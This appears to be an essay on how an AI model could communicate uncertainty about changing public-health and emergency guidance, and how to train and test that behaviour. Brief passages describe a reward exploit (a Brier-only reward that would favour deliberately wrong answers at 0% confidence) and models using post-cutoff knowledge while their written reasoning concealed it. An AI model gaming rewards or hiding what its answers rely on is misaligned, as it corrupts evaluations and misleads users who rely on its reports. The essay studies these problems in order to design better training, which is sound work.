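An assistant that expected the CDC to change its advice on masks would still have had to decide whether to tell the shopper so. Scientists, journalists and doctors often fear that people who are told about uncertainty will lose trust in the speaker or fail to act. Researchers have tested this fear in experiments, mostly with written messages from officials. The results depend on how the message describes the uncertainty and on whether the researchers measured trust or willingness to act.

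### Ranges and vague caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of wording uncertainty in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. One group saw only the estimate, 1,484,000. A second also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

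The table gives the pooled effects from all four experiments, relative to people who saw no caveat. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| What the text added | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A verbal caveat | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.55 means that the average reader of the verbal caveat had less trust in the figure than about 71% of the people who saw no caveat. For the range, that share was about 56%, and 50% would mean no difference. Some loss of trust in the figure is reasonable, since a reader who had taken it as exact has learned that it isn't. Losing trust in the source would be more worrying, but the range caused almost no such loss.

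The result also held outside the laboratory. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article that gave the unemployment rate with or without the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same for Covid-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not affect trust in its source.

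With the range, readers could see how far out the figure might be, while the verbal caveat left them to imagine it, so a sentence such as "the true figure is almost certainly within 5% of this" might do as well as a range. When the text used softer words, such as "estimated" or "around", readers trusted the figure as much as before because they didn't notice that it was uncertain. Phrases like "I think", which OpenAI preferred in 2025, could fail by reducing trust or by going unnoticed.

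Van der Bles and colleagues also halved and doubled the width of the range, but this hardly changed how uncertain readers thought the figure was, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. If the same is true of advice, a trivial doubt may put people off about as much as a serious one. An assistant should therefore leave out doubts too small to matter and say how big the others are, for instance by saying that the advice has held for twenty years or that it may change by tomorrow.

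Averages also hide differences between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises earlier studies of officials who gave ranges. Between 25% and 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while more-educated women tended to accept it. An assistant has an advantage over a leaflet because a confused user can ask it what the range means.

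### Trust and willingness to act

Unlike an unemployment figure, a claim about a vaccine or a precaution requires people to decide whether to act. If they are told the claim is uncertain, they may trust the speaker more but be less willing to follow the advice.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. In a British trial in April 2021, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers trusted messages that set out a Covid-19 vaccine's benefits, risks and uncertainties as much as messages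 written to persuade. People who were neutral or negative about the vaccine trusted the balanced messages slightly more.

Openness raised trust in Petersen's experiments, but ranges and caveats never did in van der Bles's. One plausible reason is that many people suspected health authorities of hiding something about the vaccines, so an admission was evidence of the speaker's honesty. Few people suspect a statistics office of hiding something about the number of tigers left in India, another of van der Bles's topics.

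Telling people about possible harms does not always reduce acceptance. The Communication Initiative describes an experiment with the CDC's information sheet on the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that causes cervical cancer. Some participants read the sheet and also learned that, out of about 10 million vaccinations, there were reports of 24 people being disabled and 7 possibly dying as a result. They trusted the CDC more and were more accepting of the vaccine than people who read only the sheet. But participants who also read the detailed report of each case became less trusting and less accepting.

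The summary figures may have helped because seven possible deaths in 10 million is fewer than many people had feared. If so, candour brings people's beliefs closer to the truth, and whether they become more or less willing to be vaccinated depends on what they had assumed. The case reports described the same harms, but readers probably found the stories hard to weigh against 10 million uneventful vaccinations. Koehler's experiments on false balance suggest a similar problem with quoting one vivid dissenter. An assistant should give the count first, and describe individual cases only if the user asks.

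Telling people that the evidence for a precaution is weak also makes them less inclined to take it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports trials in Norway and the United States in which participants read about wearing glasses to protect against Covid-19. Learning how uncertain the benefit was made participants less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge. One way of showing the margin of error also made the information seem less trustworthy in Norway, but the drop in the American trial was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

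The researchers regard the fall in intention as logical, since people have less reason to do something that may not work. But if glasses, like the cloth mask in the earlier example, are worth wearing whenever the chance that they work is above 5%, someone whose estimate falls from 60% to 30% should still wear them. People may not reach that conclusion on their own, so an assistant should state it: "The evidence is weak, but if you already own glasses, you lose almost nothing by wearing them."

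### When the first message turns out to be wrong

All these results concern people's first reaction. In an emergency, the advice may change within days, and the more confident message may then do more damage.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on 328 British adults in November 2020. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a new Covid-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective. The rest read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. At this point the two groups were equally trusting and equally willing to be vaccinated. Then everyone read that, according to the best new research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

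Trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell 0.34 standard deviations further on each measure among people who had heard the confident announcement. The cautious announcement was wrong too, since the new figure was outside its range of 50% to 70%, but admitting uncertainty still reduced the loss of trust and willingness.

The confident announcement also promised an end to restrictions, while the cautious one said only that this "may" be possible, so the broken promise could account for part of the difference in reactions. The correction came from outside research, not from the government. People may react differently when an agency reverses its own advice, as the CDC did on masks.

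Still, the experiment suggests how candour could lead more people to follow guidance over time. Suppose 80 out of 100 people follow a blunt instruction and 76 follow a candid one, but if later evidence contradicts the message, 60 of the first group and 70 of the second follow the next one. Across the two messages, the candid speaker gets more people to act only if the chance of a contradiction is above 57%. If the lost trust lasts through ten further messages, the threshold falls to 31%. If candour has no initial downside, as in Batteux's experiment, the candid speaker gets more people to act whenever there is any chance of a contradiction.

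By this count, an assistant has little to gain from dwelling on doubts when advice is settled, and much more in the first weeks of an outbreak. But this count treats everyone who follows the advice as a success. When the advice is wrong, as WHO's was on airborne spread, it is better if fewer people rely on it.

People also want to know why advice has changed. According to *Informed decisions about public health and social measures*, health authorities did not always candidly explain changes in their advice during the pandemic, and people sometimes took the new messages as untruthful. In a survey of 763 people hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines (*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*), almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed incomprehensible messages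 and about 61% felt that key information was missing. The survey had no comparison group, and people are not always good judges of what changed their minds, but an assistant can easily address the problem by adding a sentence that gives the reason for a change.

### Doubt that the evidence does not support

The CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism expresses far more doubt than the evidence supports. To test its effect, Böhm and three colleagues showed 2,989 American adults the old wording, the new wording or neither, in an experiment published in *Science* in 2026. People who read the new wording thought side effects more likely, were less inclined to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less, according to LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines*. The effect was similar across political affiliations, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

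This is weaker evidence than it seems that admitting doubt is dangerous, because the new page also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, which could lower trust on its own. The researchers do not regard their result as an argument against openness. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) explains that they want authorities to express doubt in proportion to the evidence, and Böhm adds that a clear recommendation should accompany it. An assistant that hedged every answer about vaccines to sound modest could do the same kind of damage as the page.

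Trust in the CDC had already fallen sharply when the experiment was published. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,205 adults in March and April, 50% said they trusted the agency's health recommendations, down from 77% a year before. Trust in state and local health departments fell less.

| Share who trust health recommendations | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
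|---|---|---|
| CDC, all adults | 77% | 50% |
| CDC, Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| CDC, Independents | 77% | 47% |
| CDC, Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| State health department, all adults | 80% | 66% |
| Local health department, all adults | 82% | 70% |

Trust in the CDC stayed around 75% from 2022 to 2025, so the reversals of 2020 evidently did not destroy it, although these figures start too late to show how much trust was lost at the time. Trust fell after the change of leadership, and 68% of those polled agreed that leaders' personal beliefs influenced federal recommendations too much. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies public knowledge of health at the University of Pennsylvania, finds this encouraging. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that people moved their trust to other organisations as the CDC's statements changed, which suggests that they were paying attention.

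An assistant that writes only "the CDC recommends this" will now persuade about two-thirds of Republicans and one-third of Democrats. It shouldn't guess a user's politics and pick a source to match. It would serve both groups better by giving the evidence behind the advice, and by saying when the local health department agrees.

### When the message comes from a chatbot

Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). A friendly answer written for one person's question may therefore win more trust than its evidence deserves. Tools for checking the chatbot's claims made users more sceptical, which is a reason to link to the official notice.

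Official pages can also have a more lasting effect than a conversation. In a trial published in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania compared a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o with standard public health materials on the HPV vaccine. According to TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, a few minutes with either raised parents' intention to vaccinate by about the same amount, but after 45 days more of those who had read the written materials still intended to vaccinate. Neil Sehgal, the study's first author, wondered whether hesitant parents would spend three minutes on a CDC page outside a trial. Because the vaccine's benefits are well established, the trial is weak evidence of how users respond when a chatbot expresses doubt.

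A disclaimer doesn't make the rest of an answer safe. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested an assistant based on Claude on 69 cases built from real US weather alerts. When the assistant could not see the alerts, 26 of its 69 answers implied that conditions were calm. That number rose to 31 when its instructions also told it to disclose that it couldn't see them. The increase could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the disclosure helped. Giving the assistant the alerts eliminated the false reassurance. But with only a neutral prompt, it then raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases with no alert, which more careful instructions prevented. One person labelled all the answers, so the exact rates are less certain than the contrast between seeing the alerts and not seeing them.

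What looks like an official notice may come from a chatbot. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that in October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager used an AI chatbot to make and then published an inaccurate graphic of where high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. An assistant that repeated the graphic as official guidance would have passed on the chatbot's mistake, which it could have caught by checking the weather service's forecast. Bittle also notes that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out things they assume people know. An assistant can do a good job of putting a real notice into plain words.

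### An answer for the village

Return to the village with the wildfire, at ten to five in the afternoon. The fire service's notice is now two hours old, and the neighbours have started posting photos. The road out is still clear, and the notice does not ask anyone to keep it free. A resident with a car asks whether to go. An assistant could write:

> Leave now by the valley road. If smoke or fire blocks it, don't drive through. Turn back and call the emergency number. The fire service's last notice, from 2.50pm, says to get ready but not to leave yet. At 4.50pm I found nothing newer. The fire was two miles away at the time of that notice, and this is the only road out. Neighbours say the fire has since crossed the ridge, but the fire service hasn't confirmed that, and I can't tell when the neighbours took their photos. I'd go without waiting for confirmation, because the road could close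 and an unnecessary trip would do little harm. I'd change this advice if the fire service confirmed that the fire was still behind the ridge, or asked your area to wait.

The experiments support some of these choices better than others.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Look up the current notice | Fadurudeen found no false reassurance when the assistant could see the alerts |
| Give the time of the notice | Judgement |
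| Say exactly what is unconfirmed, not just that "the situation is uncertain" | An extension of the results of van der Bles and colleagues, who tested figures and not reports of a fire |
| Say what would change the advice | Batteux and colleagues found that a cautious first message softened a later contradiction, but they did not test this sentence |
| Follow the doubt with a clear recommendation | Böhm and colleagues advise this, but their experiment did not test it |
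| Put the action first | Judgement |

The answer gives no percentage, although ranges did best in the experiments. Those ranges came from surveys with a known margin of error, but the assistant has two photos and an old notice, so "a 20% to 40% chance" would be a guess that looked like a measurement. If the fire service had published a probability, the assistant should have quoted it.

It also leaves out disputes that don't affect the decision. After the 2023 Maui wildfires, thousands of people shared claims that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026). A resident who asks about such a claim should get a direct answer, but residents don't need that answer before they evacuate.

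If the fire service were holding this village back so that another could use the road first, the assistant should instead begin by passing on the request to wait, unless the resident was in immediate danger.

### One short instruction

A firefighter at the door would shout "Leave now". Someone who is frightened and packing a car may not finish reading four paragraphs, and a sentence about unconfirmed photos may send them to the window to check the ridge. The experiments can't be used to settle this objection, because their participants were reading on a screen with nothing immediately at stake, and most were answering questions about figures or vaccines.

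The objection is right about the order. At 240 words a minute, the first paragraph takes five to six seconds to read, and the whole answer takes about half a minute. The resident can act on the first paragraph alone, and a passenger can read the rest in the car. In a voice conversation, the assistant should stop after the first paragraph and wait to be asked for more.

A firefighter who tells a resident to leave has seen the fire, and nobody at the door will show the resident a notice that says the opposite. An assistant hasn't seen the fire, and a resident who follows its advice to leave may check the fire service's page a minute later, read "do not leave yet", and turn round on the only road out. If the assistant has room for only one more sentence, it should warn the resident about the notice: "The fire service's 2.50pm notice says to wait, but it's two hours old."

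When the assistant and the fire service agree, the assistant can leave out even that sentence and say only, "The fire service told your area to leave at 4.40pm. Go now by the valley road."

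## How the behaviour could be trained

No developer can write out the right reply for every fire in advance, so it has to train a model to produce replies like the one for the village. Ordinary training may teach something else. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, people or a program score them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score, called the reward, favours agreement with this week's guidance, the model will learn to agree with it.

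### What raters and answer keys reward

Suppose a company had paid people in March 2020 to compare the two answers to the shopper about masks. A rater with five minutes would probably have checked the CDC's website and marked down the answer that recommended a face covering. On 4 April the same rater might have preferred that answer. If the company had trained a model on the March ratings and released it in June, the model would have learned a preference the raters had already dropped.

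Raters' opinions could also affect their scores. Republicans now trust the CDC far more than Democrats do, so the score for an answer that relied on the agency could depend on whom the company hired. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant not to change the facts in an answer to suit the user's stated view, but a rater who rewards agreement trains the model to do so.

All this is reasoning about incentives, and the closest experimental evidence involves answer keys instead of human raters. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that reasoning models are usually given a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 30% sure gets 0.3 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know, so guessing is always the better strategy. The reward is also the same whether the model says "it might be" or "it certainly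 is", so it does nothing to discourage overconfidence.

### Training on written principles and examples

One way round the problem of ageing labels is to reward how the assistant reached and presented its answer, and not whether it gave the approved conclusion. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes principles, such as "look up the current guidance and give its date" or "keep an agency's requests separate from its factual claims".
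2. It writes example questions, each with a good answer, a bad answer and a note on what is wrong with the bad one.
3. It trains the model to imitate the good answers.
4. The model answers new questions, a person or another model grades the answers against the principles, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec includes paired answers of this kind. In one pair, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The assistant searches the web and gives a dated estimate in the good answer, but presents a 2022 census figure as current in the bad one. Another pair discourages too much hedging. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the assistant says only that it is hard to know in the bad answer. In the good one, it gives the likely reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them.

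A label such as "give the date of the guidance" was still valid after 3 April 2020, when "masks are not recommended" went out of date. A grader can also check for the date without knowing whether masks work.

Training examples have to be difficult enough to teach the model something. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's October 2026 revision have overdetermined answers, so they don't show the model what to do in hard cases. An example about the CDC's page on vaccines and autism would have the same problem, because the evidence is so lopsided. One proposal is to write matched examples about changing guidance that differ in one fact. In one, the fire service's notice is two hours old, and in the other it is five minutes old and reports that the fire is still behind the ridge. The right advice may differ, which gives the model a chance to learn why.

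Principles are much less useful for teaching a model how sure to be. It can learn to write "about two in three" without being right two times in three, and no grader can detect that from one answer. Using another model as the grader doesn't solve this. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) object in *Future-as-Label* that such a grader only re-examines the information the first model had, so it can pass on the grader's own biases. They propose waiting for the event and grading the answer against the outcome.

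### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A developer needs a scoring rule to grade a probability by the outcome. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. A lower score is better. A probability of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim proves true and 0.49 if it proves false.

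Suppose a model's evidence supports a probability of 70%. The table shows how it would score on average if it stated that figure or a different one.

| Stated probability | Score if true | Score if false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the true chance is p and the model states q, its average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The squaring is needed because a penalty equal to the plain gap between the stated chance and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) would reward overconfidence. If the true chance were 70%, stating 70% would then bring an average penalty of 0.42 and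 stating 100% only 0.30, so the model would learn to claim certainty.

The first term, p(1 − p), depends on the evidence. It is 0.21 when the evidence supports 70% and about 0.05 when it supports 95%. *AlphaBet* (2026) separates these two sources of error, which are missing information and reporting something other than what the available information supports. Honest reporting gets the best expected result under a proper score, but a model that reports honestly from one outdated page will still forecast badly.

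### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

A model rewarded only for its Brier score could learn to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, which earns a perfect score. To prevent this, Damani and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and then subtracted the Brier score, so a wrong answer at 0% confidence earns nothing. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right earns p² on average. At 70% confidence that is 0.49, and the model earns more if it finds an answer that is more likely to be right.

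This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If that score replaced the Brier score here, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19, which is less than the zero the deliberately wrong one would still earn.

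Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so an error of 0.03 means a gap of three percentage points.

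| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When trained with the correctness reward, the model was right 63% of the time and its confidence was off by 37 points, which is the gap we would expect if it claimed near-certainty on every question. Subtracting the Brier score from the reward almost eliminated the overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. Asking the overconfident model to reason about its uncertainty, without retraining it, only reduced the error from 37 points to 34.

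The last column matters more for an emergency, which will rarely resemble the training questions. There the new reward halved the untrained model's error, but confidence was still off by 21 points. Later researchers have kept the basic idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from a correctness reward, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a method that trains the answer and the stated confidence separately, because the two goals can conflict.

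### Training on forecasts

The questions in that experiment had known answers. To train a model on questions whose answers nobody knew at the time, researchers have it forecast events that have since happened. They give it only material published before a chosen date, ask for several forecasts, and score each one against the outcome.

Suppose a model makes four forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.30. Training makes the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% forecasts more likely, because their scores are better (lower) than the average. A single question therefore rewards the forecasts that happened to lean towards the outcome. The model needs many questions to learn, for example, that events it rated at 80% happened 70% of the time.

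Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated by a program. On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when they combined seven of its forecasts. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Polymarket's own prices did much better than either model, scoring 0.151.

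The training was easy to get wrong. A common version of the method divides each reward by how much the rewards for that question vary, which shrinks the large penalty for a confident mistake. With that version, 39% of the forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%. In one case, the model reasoned that Ukraine would come up at a press appearance, then gave a 0% chance that President Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times there. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%, but some answers turned into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues also had to show the model each question only once, because on a second pass it learned what had happened.

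Most prediction-market questions are yes-or-no, so even a badly reasoned guess will be right about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a program to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They compared three rewards. Rewarding only correctness led to poor calibration. The reward that Damani and colleagues had used gave good calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average, so the model gained little by guessing. Adding another point for a correct answer raised this average to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

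An assistant trained on the second reward might have been honest in March 2020 but told the shopper nothing useful. Training that rewards calibration also has to give some reward for committing to an answer.

Work in 2026 has mostly confirmed that the method improves forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 5,120 settled events and tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Before this training, the model's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to every question.

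The choice of scoring rule also affects calibration. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model with five rules, all of which reward honesty in theory. Calibration error fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 with the logarithmic rule, 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be luck.

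In those studies, the models worked from evidence that someone else had chosen. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search for its own evidence during training, with filters to block anything published after each question's cutoff. The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. That difference is too small to mean much, and on the usual definition of the score, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. Still, an assistant in an emergency has to find the current notice before it can weigh it, so training it to search is a useful step.

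### When a hedged answer beats silence

A calibrated model still has to decide whether to answer firmly, hedge or stay silent. OpenAI's 2025 ranking orders the outcomes, but a developer needs numbers to train on, and OpenAI has not published any. For illustration, a developer might give 1 for a confident right answer, 0.6 for a hedged right one, 0 for no answer, −0.5 for a hedged wrong one and −2 for a confident wrong one.

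If p is the chance of being right, a hedged answer scores 0.6p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, or 1.1p − 0.5. This is above zero, the score for silence, when p is above about 45%. A confident answer scores p − 2(1 − p) on average, or 3p − 2, which is higher than the hedged answer's score when p is above about 79%. An assistant that gave masks a two-in-three chance of helping would therefore hedge, because a hedged answer would score 0.23 on average and a confident one would score zero.

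A heavier penalty for confident mistakes raises the second threshold and leaves the first where it was.

| Reward for a confident wrong answer | Hedge instead of staying silent above | Drop the hedge above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 45% | 56% |
| −2 | 45% | 79% |
| −5 | 45% | 92% |
| −10 | 45% | 96% |

A developer could use −2 for trivia and −10 for drug doses. With these values, silence is never the best choice on a yes-or-no question, because one of the two answers has at least an even chance of being right. Silence makes sense only when a question has many possible answers, such as which of a dozen roads is open.

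The thresholds also depend on calibration. A model that estimates an 85% chance of being right will answer confidently. If it is right only 65% of the time, its average reward will be −0.05, compared with 0.22 for hedging. Training on the ranking alone would eventually discourage such answers, but having the model state a probability, and scoring that, gives much more exact feedback.

These rewards apply to claims about what is true, not to judgments about which precautions are worth taking. An easy precaution such as wearing a scarf can be worth taking even if the chance that it helps is well below 45%, so an assistant should not need that much confidence before mentioning it.

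### Questions that settle late or never

Forecasting researchers choose questions that settle quickly. The generated questions in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) settle three to seven days after the forecast, and the comparison of scoring rules used periods of 7 to 90 days. The dispute over airborne spread, by contrast, lasted well over a year. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues discarded events whose outcome they could not establish with high confidence. That makes the rewards more reliable, but a model trained this way gets no practice on the disputes that are hardest to settle.

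A developer could use a substitute for the outcome. When it doesn't use the outcome, the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats prediction-market prices as the best available estimate of the true probability. For official guidance, this would partly bring back the problem with raters. Traders in March 2020 had also read WHO's statements, and a model rewarded for matching their prices would have learned the prevailing opinion.

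A better option may be to break a dispute into smaller questions with definite answers, such as whether researchers will report live virus in hospital air by a given date. A developer can settle that question without deciding what "airborne" means. The developer should not treat the agency's later position as the correct answer unless the question is what the agency will do. A developer who settled questions about vaccines and autism by checking the CDC's website in December 2025 would have trained the model to believe something false.

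Even then, one emergency provides little independent evidence. The answers to a hundred questions about the same virus may all depend on how it spreads, so a model that gets this right by luck will look skilled on all of them.

### Learning to be contrarian

The easiest training cases to collect are the famous reversals, such as masks and airborne spread. A model trained mainly on these would learn that official guidance is usually wrong. Suppose half the training cases are reversals, but only 5% of official statements are wrong in practice. A weak warning sign that is twice as likely to appear when guidance is wrong as when it is right should raise the model's estimate from 5% to about 10%. If the model instead starts from the 50% it learned in training, its estimate will rise to 67%, and it will tell the user that the guidance is probably wrong.

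If official advice was later reversed in half the training cases, the Brier score will reward a model for starting from a 50% chance of reversal, even if the real rate is lower. The developer therefore has to include advice that held up, in roughly its true proportion, as a fair test would. Current models also know how the famous cases ended, so rewarding one in 2026 for "predicting" that the CDC would change its advice on masks mostly rewards memory.

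### From forecasts to advice

There is some evidence that calibration carries over to new tasks. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on forecasts also improved its calibration on general-knowledge and science questions. But training on short-answer questions alone did not improve its yes-or-no forecasts, even though those two tasks seem much more alike. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which tested a separate program for estimating how likely an AI agent is to be right, found that the skill transfers best between tasks that require similar thinking.

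Advice would be harder to train than any of these. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them, and the reply to the villager would be harder still to grade because it combines a dated notice, unconfirmed photos and a recommendation. The nearest health example is *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), which trained a model to predict from patients' earlier hospital notes what their later notes would record. The model slightly outperformed GPT-5. But even if a model predicts that a patient will get worse, the doctor still has to work out which treatment would prevent it.

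A developer could combine the two methods. During training, the model would list the factual claims its advice depends on and give each a probability, for example 40% that the fire has crossed the ridge. The developer would use the Brier score to grade every claim that later events settled. A grader applying the written principles would check the rest, including whether the wording matched the probabilities and whether the advice followed from them. It could mark down an answer that gave a 40% chance that the fire had crossed the ridge but told the villager there was nothing to worry about.

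| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Write principles with good and bad example answers | In use, though not as a set built around changing guidance |
| Reward correctness and honest confidence together | Tried on questions with known answers |
| Reward probabilities once outcomes are known | Tried on news and market questions, and on hospital notes |
| Train the model to search for its own evidence | Tried on market questions |
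| Set rewards for firm, hedged and missing answers | Proposal, with illustrative values |
| Split disputes over guidance into questions that settle | Proposal |
| Grade whole answers for wording and advice | Proposal for this use |

The parts of the training may interfere with one another. In a second experiment, on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty and then applied their combined reward. On other subjects, this model had a lower calibration error than one trained without the examples (0.18 compared with 0.25), but it was also less accurate (43.8% compared with 50.9%). The examples improved the model's confidence estimates but may have caused it to lose some of its knowledge.

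## How answers could be tested against what was later learned

A developer could use a replay test to find out how well it has trained an assistant to handle changing guidance. The developer would ask the assistant a past question, give it only the evidence available on a chosen date, and score the answer against what people later learned.

### A replay test step by step

1. **Choose the questions by a rule fixed in advance.** The rule might take every recommendation that five named agencies made to the public in one quarter, whether or not they later changed it.
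2. **Collect the documents.** For each date, the testers store the guidance, studies and news that an assistant could have found that day.
3. **Ask at several dates.** They might ask once a week for six months, in a new conversation each time so that the assistant cannot see its earlier answers.
4. **Score belief, advice and wording separately.** Belief is the probability the assistant gives to a claim, which the Brier score compares with the outcome. Advice is what it tells the user to do. Wording covers such things as whether the answer dates its sources and says what is unconfirmed.

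The scores are separate because an answer can be good in one way and bad in another. On 30 March 2020, an assistant might have written clearly, dated its claims well, and given masks a 60% chance of helping, but still told the shopper to leave the scarf at home. A single grade would not show the developer that only the advice needed fixing.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) used a fixed rule to produce many of its questions. A program took official releases from calendars published before the test date and set each threshold by formula. One question was whether British growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. Testers could do something similar with guidance by taking every item on a vaccine committee's published agenda and asking whether the recommendation will change within six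 months.

### How later information gets in

Leakage occurs when information from after the chosen date reaches the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen through the training data, the search results and the choice of questions.

Current models have been trained on text that says how the famous reversals ended. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes the same problem with central banks' statements, where a model's training data may include commentary from 2021 and 2022 showing that inflation rose.

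Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't make it a fair test subject for earlier questions. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 477 settled questions to nine models and told them to use only what they could have known before 2023. The models did much better on events from before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned anything from after 2022, so reading it would not have revealed that they were using later knowledge. On questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ended around the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions too recent for either model.

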